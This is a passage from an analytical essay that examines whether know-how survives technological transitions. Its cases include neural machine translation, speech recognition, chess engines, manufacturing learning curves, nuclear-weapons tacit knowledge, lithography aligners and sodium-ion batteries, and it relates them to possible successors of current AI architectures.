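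| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Someone who compared the methods only on the smallest collection would have dismissed the neural one. The old practice of searching more widely for the best sentence also failed, because neural translations got worse when the search considered too many candidates.

Text in a single language was harder to reuse, because the neural formula has no separate P(*e*) for it to improve. It carried over only after researchers invented a new way to use it. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) machine-translated the text back into the source language and trained on the resulting pairs as if they were ordinary parallel texts. This improved translation between English and German by 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU points.

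Google's data did not guarantee it a lead either, though it had 100 to 1,000 times as much as the largest public collection. In emails that became evidence in the US antitrust case against the company (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2019), Google engineer Eric Lehman wrote that deep learning had "reset the translation game" and that past advantages were "sort of wiped out". Google had done well because it had also invested heavily in deep learning, but a small start-up still beat its new translator on benchmarks.

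### Why BLEU survived

BLEU counts how many of a translation's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a human translation. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are these shares over a whole test set, the score is

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4),

where *B* lowers the score of translations that are too short. Suppose the human wrote "the river froze because it was cold" and the machine wrote "since" in place of "because". The machine matches six of seven words, four of six pairs, two of five triples and no sequence of four, though its translation is perfectly good.

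BLEU scores only the finished text, so it works with any translation method. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU, with little change from year to year. Researchers proposed at least 108 alternatives in that decade, but most papers used BLEU alone, probably because it allowed comparison with earlier work.

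A metric can carry over to a new method and still misjudge it. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) cites evidence that BLEU underrates translation systems that aren't phrase-based, which puts any successor to phrase-based systems at a disadvantage. Neural systems won anyway, because their lead was large and people could confirm it. For *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) asked judges to rank anonymous translations side by side. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that, among systems trained only on the supplied data, Edinburgh's neural systems came first or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered.

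BLEU has since lost its position. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) says that the most successful automatic metrics are now trained neural networks.

The second change, from LSTMs to Transformers, was easier. The Transformer's inventors, most of them at Google, tested it in 2017 on the same English–German and English–French benchmarks that Wu and colleagues had used. They kept the parallel texts, the BLEU metric, the practice of splitting words into smaller units and the training objective, and beat the LSTM system in their first paper.

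### Speech recognition

Older speech recognisers used hidden Markov models. Such a model represents a word as a chain of hidden states, roughly the parts of its sounds, and calculates which chain best explains a recording. The calculation requires P(*x* | *s*), the probability of the sound *x* given state *s*, for every hundredth of a second. These recognisers estimated that probability with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves.

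A neural network does the reverse and estimates P(*s* | *x*), the probability of each state given the sound. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(*x* | *s*) = P(*s* | *x*) × P(*x*) / P(*s*).

P(*x*) is the same for every state, so engineers can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common each state is. If the network gives 0.6 to a state that occurs 30% of the time and 0.2 to one that occurs 5% of the time, the results are 2 and 4, so the rarer state fits the sound better. This conversion let engineers replace the Gaussian mixtures while keeping the pronunciation dictionaries, the language models and the programs that search for the best sentence. The old recognisers also helped to train the networks by labelling each moment of a recording with its state.

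These hybrids were hard to beat. An end-to-end model turns sound into text with one network and no hidden Markov model. *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (2018) compares both kinds on Switchboard, which contains 300 hours of telephone calls. On the easier part of the test, the best end-to-end model listed from 2016 got 25.8% of words wrong, one from 2018 got 13.1% wrong, and the hybrid got 8.3% wrong.

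In April 2019, Google researchers used a method called SpecAugment, which hid random parts of the training recordings from an end-to-end model, and reduced the error on the same test to 6.8%. A month later, *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019) found hybrids still clearly ahead on recorded audiobooks when neither kind of model used such a method. So the end-to-end models needed a new training method as well as a new architecture.

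The year end-to-end systems overtook the hybrids also depends on the comparison. *An improved hybrid CTC-Attention model for speech recognition* (2018) credits Baidu's end-to-end system, Deep Speech 2, with state-of-the-art accuracy in 2016. The same paper shows that an older component, the separate language model, was still useful. Adding one to the paper's own end-to-end system reduced the error rate on audiobooks from 4.43% to 3.34%.

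### Computer vision

Before 2012, most image recognition systems started from features that people had designed, such as formulas for detecting edges. A standard classifier then learned which combinations of features indicated a cat or a car. Le, who worked on images before translation, told The New York Times that supplying such definitions felt like cheating.

AlexNet, a convolutional network, learned its own features from ImageNet's labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, its top five predictions missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Entrants used hand-designed features when the competition began in 2010, so the dataset, the error measure and the GPUs used to train AlexNet all dated from the time of the older method. But skill in designing features lost most of its value within a few years.

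The next vision architecture came from language processing. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a Transformer as if they were words. An image 224 pixels wide and high becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 squares. After training on very large image collections, the network matched or beat the best convolutional networks with substantially less computation. Know-how from a different field replaced some of what vision researchers had learned about convolutions. Later experiments with modern training recipes showed that convolutional networks hadn't reached their limit.

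### Chess engines

Stockfish, a free chess program, has two main parts. An evaluation function scores each position, and a search looks many moves ahead for the line of play that leads to the best score. The search uses the alpha-beta method, which stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. For years, experts wrote the evaluation function by hand, using ideas such as king safety.

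In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, NNUE, to replace the handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its calculation without starting again. The network therefore runs quickly on ordinary processors. It was trained on millions of positions, using scores from a moderately deep search. Since a search needs an evaluation, the handcrafted one probably helped to train its replacement, much as a teacher does in distillation.

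AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2017, kept much less. It started from the rules of chess and played against itself, with no human games, opening books or handcrafted evaluation. It didn't use alpha-beta search either. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the rest. The same method worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

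Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points higher than an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Comparison | Elo difference | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, 2017 | about 100 | 64% |
| NNUE against handcrafted evaluation, one processor thread | 93 | 63% |
| NNUE against handcrafted evaluation, eight threads | 89 | 63% |
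| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11, 2020 | about 130 | 68% |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) against Stockfish 7 (2016) | at least 400 | 91% |

The AlphaZero figure follows from the match result, and the Stockfish 12 figure comes from Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. Stockfish's developers calculate that the program gained about 80 points a year between versions 7 and 14, so replacing the evaluation added little more than a year of ordinary progress. The gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 was similar to that gain. The two figures come from different opponents and conditions, but there is no sign in them that keeping the old search held Stockfish back.

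According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers soon went back to the old evaluation for positions in which one side had many more pieces, because it was faster, and gained another 20 points. They did not remove it completely until 2024. By then they had also used know-how from the more radical design to improve Stockfish, training its networks on positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

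### Lisp machines

Lisp machines were computers designed to run Lisp, the main language of symbolic, rule-based AI. Lisp ran badly on the shared computers of the 1970s. It stores a list as a chain of nodes, each with one pointer to an item and another to the next node. The PDP-10, a common research computer, packed both pointers into 36 bits. Each 18-bit pointer could refer to only 262,144 addresses, which was too few for large AI programs.

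Engineers at MIT therefore built their own machine. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that a short program for calculating factorials took 160 bits on it and 576 on the PDP-10. Several of the engineers helped found Symbolics, which began selling such machines in 1981. The company's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988, and it went bankrupt a few years later.

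Graylin and colleagues mostly blame management. Symbolics had no clear goal and designed everything itself, from the chips to the email software. It also lost business when the US government stopped paying for AI projects connected with missile defence. A former employee quoted in *symbolics lisp machines* emphasises the competition. Customers wanted computers that could also run their other software, and came to see Symbolics machines as special-purpose hardware. The employee admits that the company was "slow to acknowledge this".

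Symbolics customers could move to general-purpose workstations and keep using Lisp. Neural networks had no part in this. Specialised hardware can evidently lose its market even while people still use the method it was designed for.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Kept | Dropped | Rebuilt or added | Time to overtake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation | Parallel texts, BLEU | Phrase tables, alignment models | Vocabulary, use of single-language text, fast translation software | About two years after the 2014 papers; Transformers won in their first paper |
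| Speech recognition | Recordings, error rates, language models; hidden Markov models for a time | Gaussian mixtures, later hidden Markov models | Training methods for end-to-end models | About three years on Switchboard (2016 to 2019) |
| Computer vision | ImageNet, GPUs | Hand-designed features, later convolutions | Larger image collections | 23 years for convolutional networks (1989 to 2012); vision Transformers drew level in their first paper |
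| Chess engines | Stockfish: search and testing system. AlphaZero: the rules | Stockfish: handcrafted evaluation. AlphaZero: nearly all chess engineering | Networks and positions to train them on | AlphaZero won its first published match; Stockfish changed under three years later |
| Lisp machines | Lisp and programs written in it | Specialised chips and system software | Lisp for ordinary workstations | Product revenue fell 45% in two years |

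The cases only roughly support the natural reading that data, metrics and general hardware remain useful after a change of method, while engineering specific to the old method doesn't.

Old data stayed useful where the new system still learned from human examples. AlphaZero used no human examples because it could produce as many games as it needed. Old data can also lose value when a cheaper kind becomes useful. In his email, Lehman drew the "startling conclusion" from BERT that training on raw text could largely replace the huge amounts of user feedback behind Google's search results.

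Hardware has a mixed record too. GPUs remained useful when the field moved from convolutional networks to Transformers, but phrase-based translation had given Google's engineers little reason to own them. The neural translation project needed 2,000 extra GPUs, and one of its engineers was certain that the product would fail without TPUs. That hardware came from Google's other work on neural networks. Jeff Dean, who had called for the TPU, told The New York Times that special-purpose chips are normally a bad idea, but that neural networks are general enough to justify one. Unlike Lisp machines, which were specialised for a programming language, TPUs are specialised for an operation that many methods share.

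The clearest exceptions are in engineering. Hidden Markov models and alpha-beta search are both highly specific to a method, yet both outlived the component they originally worked with. In each case a neural network could supply the single number that the rest of the system expected, so engineers had to replace only one part. How well the new part fits into the old system seems to be a better predictor of whether know-how survives than how general the know-how is. Know-how is therefore more likely to carry over to a successor that developers can attach to a language model, such as a memory that keeps learning. If a new system replaced everything at once, as neural translation did, only the data, tests and chips would carry over, because they lie outside the system.

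In all five cases the task stayed the same, such as translating French into English or finding a winning move in chess, so the old tests remained relevant. A successor meant to do things that language models can't do would need new tests, and its developers might not recognise early progress without them. AlphaZero is the closest of these cases to a new learning regime, but it had an advantage that a robot learning from the physical world lacks, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and very fast.

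### The selection problem

These cases are all famous because the new method won, so, like the examples of optimisers and chips, they make carry-over look more common than it is among good ideas in general.

Suppose researchers propose 100 methods with equal potential, and half of them can use existing resources. If 20 of those 50 succeed within a few years but only 2 of the other 50 do, 20 of the 22 successes (91%) will have used existing resources. The chance that the method needed for AGI suits today's chips and data is still 50% in this example, but a forecaster who counted only the successes might put it at 91%.

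Some methods that had to wait for resources are known because the resources eventually arrived. Le and his colleagues went back to network designs from the 1990s that researchers had long ignored. Schuster published a paper on neural networks in 1997 that hardly anyone cited for 15 years, but about 150 papers cited it in 2016 alone. Counted from the LSTM, which also dates from 1997, neural translation took 19 years to reach Google's users instead of two. Nobody can list the ideas still waiting for resources, but the hardware lottery suggests there may be many.

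The bias matters less for predicting which method will succeed next. Laboratories will probably first try the proposals that suit their data centres, as they have in the past, and the next success is likely to be one of those. But if none of those proposals can produce AGI, the speed at which earlier successful methods took over is weak evidence of how long the right one would take.

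## Learning-curve studies from manufacturing

Factory records are less affected by this selection problem, because economists can study products that failed as well as ones that succeeded. Researchers can also use these records to measure carry-over directly. The most useful studies for this are of memory chips and a passenger jet on which Lockheed lost several billion dollars.

### The learning curve

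In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. If *E* is experience, measured as the number of units built so far, the cost of a unit is

cost = *A* × *E*^(−*b*),

where *A* is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, which is the fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). For *b* = 0.32 it is 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $11.

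Now suppose the factory switches to a new product with the same curve, and only part of the old experience still counts.

| Share of experience kept | Equivalent units | Cost of the next unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,024 | $11 |
| Half | 512 | $13 |
| 10% | 102 | $23 |
| 1% | 10 | $47 |
| None | 1 | $100 |

Losing half of the experience undoes one of the ten doublings, so 90% of the benefit, measured in doublings, carries over. Recovery time depends on the pace of production. A factory that starts again from nothing gets back to $11 in about a day if it makes a thousand units a day, but takes about 50 years if it makes 20 a year.

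### Seven generations of memory chips

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studies DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. It uses quarterly sales figures for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations from the 4K chip, which stores about 4,000 bits, to the 16M chip. Early in a generation, as many as 90% of the chips can be faulty, and engineers adjust the process until fewer than 10% are.

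The firms' costs were not available, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices. In their model, a firm with market share *s* has a cost of

price × (1 − *s*/1.8),

where 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The cost is 44% of the price for a firm that has the market to itself and 90% for one with an 18% share. Competition alone could therefore halve the price of a chip without anyone learning anything, and the formula corrects for this.

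The learning rate averaged 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one more, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. But a firm's competitors together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so it had learned more from their production than from its own.

Irwin and Klenow measured carry-over by estimating how much each chip of the previous generation added to experience with the new one. A 4K chip counted as 0.36 of a 16K chip, and a 256K chip as 0.13 of a 1M chip. The estimate for the step from 16K to 64K was 0.31, but too uncertain to rule out zero. In the other four cases, the old chips contributed practically nothing. Market entry fits this pattern, since seven firms that had never made DRAM began producing the 64K chip while five others left.

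The estimates of zero may understate how much firms learned from earlier chips. One is for a 16K chip redesigned to run on five volts, and it is hard to believe that making the original 16K chip didn't help with that. The model also gives each firm its own starting cost in each generation, so general skill, such as knowing how to keep a production line clean, would lower that cost and not count as carry-over. The knowledge that hardly carried over was probably the fine adjustment of a process to one particular chip, which resembles tuning a training recipe to one architecture.

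Individual estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for steady technical progress that didn't depend on production, their estimated learning rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18% to 1%, although the average across all the chips stayed close to 20%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, finds weaker learning once it accounts for firms making several products at once.

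Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found the opposite for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, and described learning between generations as "pervasive". The results thus conflict for two kinds of memory chip from the same industry and period, so neither can supply a general figure for carry-over.

Learning also depends on what managers do. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on reducing faults, whereas most earlier studies had treated it as a by-product of volume. It also finds that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed a process and is lost when the process moves. Firms can limit such losses. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who regularly compared faults in a German and an American plant making the same 64K chip and said that an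 improvement at one plant quickly reached the others.

### Forgetting at Lockheed

Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses data on the labour hours for each of the first 238. The hours followed an ordinary learning curve down to plane 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Then they began to rise. The standard formula can't explain the rise, because it predicts hours from the total number built, which never falls.

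Benkard therefore let experience decay. If *q* is the number of planes finished in a month, experience in the next month is

*E*ₜ = δ*E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁,

where δ is the share that survives each month. The best estimate of δ was 0.96, so 0.96^12, or 61%, survived a year. Adding decay to the model removed about three quarters of the variation that the standard curve had left unexplained.

When experience decays, steady production brings improvement only up to a limit. At two planes a month, experience levels off at 2/(1 − 0.96) = 50 planes, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. If production drops to one plane a month, experience gradually falls towards 25. With Benkard's estimate of 0.63 for *b*, halving experience in this way raises the labour per plane by 55%. Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year.

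"Forgetting" here can include know-how lost when workers leave or change jobs, as well as what individuals forget. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often couldn't get the same people back. Its union contract also gave senior workers a claim to better jobs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. An assembly could take four weeks, so even workers who stayed in one job rarely repeated a task.

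In 1978 Lockheed began building a variant, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Benkard estimates that each plane of the older type counted as 0.70 of a plane towards experience with the new one. The first L-1011-500 therefore needed only about 25% more labour than another plane of the older type would have, since 0.70^(−0.63) = 1.25. Labour hours per plane fell sixfold between the first plane and the 112th, so nearly 90% of that improvement would carry over, measured on a logarithmic scale. But these were two versions of one aircraft, built in the same plants, and Benkard treats 0.70 as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over between different aircraft.

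A rival explanation, that building two models at once is less efficient, fits the data almost as well overall. Benkard rejects it because the hours had started to rise before the new model arrived and kept rising for about two years afterwards, although Lockheed was still building the same two models and had increased its output.

Benkard doubts that forgetting is important in every industry. At the time, researchers had found it only in aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchises, all of which depend heavily on labour and often lose workers.

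### Tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons

Labour hours can show that experience disappeared, but not what it consisted of. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines what bomb designers know. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a diagram, can be stored and copied. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, exists only in people, who pass it on by working together. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nobody designed a nuclear weapon for two generations, this tacit knowledge might die out, and later designers would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

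Part of their evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff, which MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* also reports. One designer said that newcomers with the right physics background needed five years to become useful. Another tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't.

They also point to Soviet designers, who had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project. According to Yuli Khariton, who led the design, his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. But the four years do not measure missing skill, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war.

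The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a closer parallel to a change of architecture. Its staff had access to the written results from Los Alamos, the first laboratory, but chose a different design, with a uranium hydride core. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one didn't even destroy the tower that held the bomb. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened. Both the new design and the lack of experience contributed to the delay, but it isn't possible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

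The main objection to the thesis is that newcomers have often succeeded. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret experiment at Livermore in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons designed one from unclassified information. They didn't have to build it, though, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns machining, explosives and assembly. The first test in every other country also seems to have worked, usually without much help from people who had done it before, which is a bigger problem for the thesis. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument.

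They also give three reasons why reinvention would be easier than invention. People would know the task was possible, they could draw on skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and they might settle for a cruder weapon. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say their research does not rule out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly.

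The United States has since provided a partial test by ending nuclear explosions in 1992 while keeping its laboratories. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists using modern physics to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, new supercomputers and experiments that stop short of an explosion have helped the laboratories train a new generation. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability depends on expert judgement. Expensive substitutes for practice seem to have preserved some of the skill, but without a full test nobody can tell how much.

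### How far the comparison with AI goes

The two economic studies measure the cost of making more of the same product, but AI developers rarely make the same product repeatedly. Aircraft makers avoid changing their process once production has begun, while an AI laboratory may change its methods with every model. A learning rate of 20% therefore can't be used to predict the speed of research. The studies are more useful for showing which knowledge is easily lost.

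A copied program works exactly like the original, and a trained model doesn't get worse when the people who trained it leave. MacKenzie writes that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one, whereas re-creating a lost skill may be as hard as acquiring it the first time. But copying the weights exactly only reproduces the old model. To use it in a successor, developers have to convert or distil it, and the conversion experiments needed a good deal of judgement about what to change.

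Know-how also decays only when people stop practicing. Engineers who switch from Transformers to another kind of neural network still train networks every day, so Benkard's 0.70 for a new variant fits them better than the 61% that survived a year. Forgetting would matter more if the successor relied on a method that hardly anyone has used for decades, such as the hand-written rules of the 1970s.

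Small AI experiments are like chips, since a laboratory can run thousands of them and soon relearn whatever can be learned that way. The largest training runs are more like airliners, because there are few each year and each mistake is expensive. Skills that come only from large runs, such as judging how linear attention affects reasoning, would take longest to rebuild.

Much of what outsiders can't read about AI is secret rather than tacit. A company's tuned settings may be missing from its papers but present in its files, and the same company could consult them when it builds a successor. Practitioners' accounts suggest that at least three things remain hard to write down:

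- **Which details of a program matter.** Even Quoc Le couldn't always explain his own translation code to Google's engineers.
- **What a small experiment implies for a large model.** MiniMax's researchers still couldn't judge this after designing new tests for their hybrid.
- **Where to look when training fails.** MiniMax's researchers had to search layer by layer for the rounding error that held up reinforcement learning.

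Some of this know-how can be written down once somebody solves the problem. For example, anyone can now copy the fixes that MiniMax published. But developers of another architecture will probably run into different faults and will need to diagnose them, a skill that is much harder to copy than a fix.

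## Industries whose core technology was replaced

Skill in diagnosing unfamiliar faults matters most when the core of a product changes, as it did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and diesel engines replaced steam. Business historians have studied many such changes, but they often don't separate whether the old know-how helped with the new technology from whether the companies that had it survived.

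A company's know-how can carry over to a new technology and still benefit a competitor more. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes how engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s. RCA saw little reason to pursue it. Sony, then a small company, used such radios to enter the American market, and for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA. RCA's know-how turned out to be very useful, but mostly to Sony. The argument that a dead end in AI would waste little time is about whether the know-how remains useful, so it can hold even if today's leading laboratories aren't the ones that benefit.

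### Changes that build on skills and changes that destroy them

In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed sorting major technical advances into competence-enhancing ones, which build on what established firms know, and competence-destroying ones, which make that knowledge obsolete. Their paper tested the idea on cement, airlines and minicomputers from each industry's beginnings until 1980, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*.

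In cement, the rotary kiln of the 1890s was competence-destroying, because skill with the older upright kilns was of little use in running it. The longer rotary kilns of the next decade or so were competence-enhancing. Across the three industries, new firms tended to introduce the competence-destroying advances, after which the industry became more turbulent, while established firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing ones, after which it became more settled.

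This is only indirect evidence about carry-over, because it concerns firms. A new firm may take the lead because the old knowledge has become useless, or because it hired people who had that knowledge. Deciding which skills an advance destroyed also takes judgement, and someone who already knows that newcomers won may be too quick to call the advance competence-destroying.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

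Henderson and Clark studied changes that looked minor but ruined established firms. They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from "architectural knowledge" of how the components work together. Their example was a company that makes large electric ceiling fans.

| | Links between components stay the same | Links between components change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ideas behind the components stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade | Architectural: a portable fan |
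| **Ideas behind the components change** | Modular: a digital dial in place of an analogue one on a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

A portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control. But the motor now sits in the room, next to the blade, so its size and weight affect the rest of the design in new ways.

A laboratory's architectural knowledge in this sense would include, for example, how its attention layers interact with its optimiser, number formats and serving software. This is different from the architecture of a neural network, which is a pattern of computations. When MiniMax switched to linear attention, it changed one component of the network, but many of these interactions changed too. A change that looks like a new component can therefore be an architectural innovation for the laboratory that adopts it.

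Firms rarely write this knowledge down. Henderson and Clark find it in habits, such as which groups of engineers meet every week and which information they have learned to ignore. These habits save time while the design is stable, but nobody examines them. In the 1970s one carmaker designed a bonnet in a new, thinner steel using its traditional methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel although no one knew quite why. In tests, the bonnet vibrated with the engine.

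Henderson and Clark tested their theory on photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuits on chips. An aligner positions a mask, a stencil of the circuit, over a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating and shines light through the mask. Henderson and Clark collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The table shows shares of cumulative sales over that period.

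| Generation | Leading firm | Its share | Its share of the next generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligners | Cobilt | 44% | None listed |
| Proximity aligners | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanners | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First steppers | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second steppers | Nikon | 70% | |

No leader kept its place, though nearly all of them invested heavily in the next generation. The best-documented failure is Kasper Instruments, which by 1973 supplied about half of the market for contact aligners. In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer during exposure, which can damage both, so a proximity aligner holds the mask a tiny distance away. Kasper was the first to offer this option, in 1973, but it only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. That mechanism hardly affected the result in a contact aligner, but in a proximity aligner it had to hold the mask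 exactly parallel to the wafer at exactly the right height.

When customers complained, Kasper blamed the customers' own processing errors, which had been the usual cause of trouble with its contact aligners. When Canon released a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism, Kasper's engineers judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines and called it a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA's engineers later made the same mistake about Nikon's stepper.

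Most of the interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, when the winners were already known. Kasper also had other problems, including poor automatic alignment and several changes of top management. A statistical follow-up by Henderson supports the general pattern. She found that established firms invested heavily in new technologies but got less out of them than new entrants did, according to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*.

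Know-how carried over much better than market leadership did. Henderson and Clark write that much of the technical knowledge from one generation could be used in the next, because the light sources, lenses and alignment systems rested on the same principles throughout. The technology evidently kept improving through four changes of leader, as the smallest feature an aligner could print shrank from 15 or 20 microns to under half a micron in roughly 25 years.

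### From magnetic tape to batteries

Sony's lithium-ion battery is often cited as an example of know-how that carried over to an entirely different product. Sony already made recording tape by coating plastic film with a thin, even layer of magnetic powder, and battery electrodes are made in a similar way, by coating metal foil with a powder that can store lithium.

| Step | Magnetic tape | Lithium-ion battery | Sodium-ion battery |
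| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix a powder with binder and solvent | Magnetic powder | Lithium compound; graphite or other carbon | Sodium compound; hard carbon |
| Coat a moving sheet | Plastic film | Aluminium and copper foil | Usually aluminium foil for both electrodes |
| Dry, press and cut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wind | Onto a reel | Into a roll, with a separator between the electrodes | As for lithium-ion |
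| Add electrolyte, seal and charge | No | Yes | Yes |

According to the online digest 1440, managers in Sony's battery division realised that lines for making film could produce electrode sheets instead. This saved Sony money on equipment, and other manufacturers adopted the same method.

Akira Yoshino, a researcher at the chemical company Asahi Kasei, had developed a working lithium-ion cell by the mid-1980s. But the company had never made rechargeable batteries and owned no coating or winding equipment (Asia Business Daily, *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*), so it had to find every material and machine for itself. Sony brought the first lithium-ion battery to market in 1991. The comparison with Sony suggests that skill in a process can matter as much as understanding how the product works. It doesn't show how much time Sony's tape lines saved, since Sony also had a battery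 business and Asahi Kasei didn't.

Sony no longer makes these batteries, but the coating method is still standard. Asia Business Daily's *Sanyo Leads Market Share with Nickel-Metal Hydride and Lithium-Ion Battery Success* reports that Sony sold the business to Murata, another Japanese company, after repeated fires and large recalls.

### From lithium to sodium

Sodium-ion batteries better fit the claim that know-how would carry over to a new AI architecture. They work like lithium-ion batteries, except that sodium ions move between the electrodes instead of lithium ions, and manufacturers can make them with nearly the same steps.

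The companies investing in sodium-ion batteries are largely the ones that lead in lithium. IEA's *Sodium-ion battery momentum grows, but challenges remain* (2026) lists projects by the three largest battery makers, CATL and BYD of China and LG Energy Solution of South Korea. LG chose its existing plant in Nanjing for a pilot line. CATL spent 5 billion yuan on sodium-ion lines at its Fuding site, which can make 40 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, and plans four times as much at another site (CATL, 2026). Because both companies added sodium lines at existing sites, these cases are better evidence that staff, buildings and skill carry over than that individual machines can be reused. Meanwhile, Natron, an American company that made only sodium-ion batteries, has shut down.

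Even so, the change has been slow. Researchers have worked on sodium-ion batteries since the early 1980s, but the first car to use one went on sale only in late 2023. In 2025 the world produced less than 1% as many sodium-ion batteries as lithium-ion ones. CATL said in April 2025 that large-scale production had begun (Charged EVs, *CATL to deploy sodium-ion EV batteries at commercial scale in 2026*). A year later it announced that mass production would start in the last quarter of 2026 (Zhang, *CATL to Start Mass Production of Sodium-Ion Batteries in Fourth Quarter*, 2026). In between, according to its chief scientist, its engineers had to solve production problems specific to sodium (BEST Magazine, *CATL ramps up sodium-ion production*, 2026).

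Sales are still small compared with capacity. CATL expected to ship 1 GWh of sodium-ion storage systems by the end of 2026. It also expected 10,000 to 20,000 electric cars to use its sodium-ion batteries that year, according to AutoTechInsight's *CATL executive expects uptake of at least 10,000 EVs*. At 50 kilowatt-hours per car, 20,000 cars would need another 1 GWh. The combined 2 GWh is 5% of the Fuding lines' annual capacity.

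The main obstacle for sodium-ion batteries is how good lithium-ion batteries have become. The latest sodium-ion cells store up to 175 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with up to 205 for the cheaper kind of lithium-ion cell. At current lithium prices, sodium-ion is also not yet cheaper for most uses, according to the IEA. It already competes in very cold places, because the newest cells keep about 90% of their capacity at −40 °C. Know-how that carries over can therefore make a successor easy to build without creating demand for it. A new AI architecture that was only cheaper would face the same competition from highly tuned Transformers, but one that could do things Transformers can't would have uses where it could compete from the start.

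### Vacuum-tube makers after the transistor

In a vacuum tube, a small voltage controls how many electrons cross an empty space from a heated piece of metal. A transistor does the same job inside a solid crystal. To make transistors, engineers had to grow very pure crystals and add traces of other elements in the right places, so skill at sealing glass and pumping out air was of little use.

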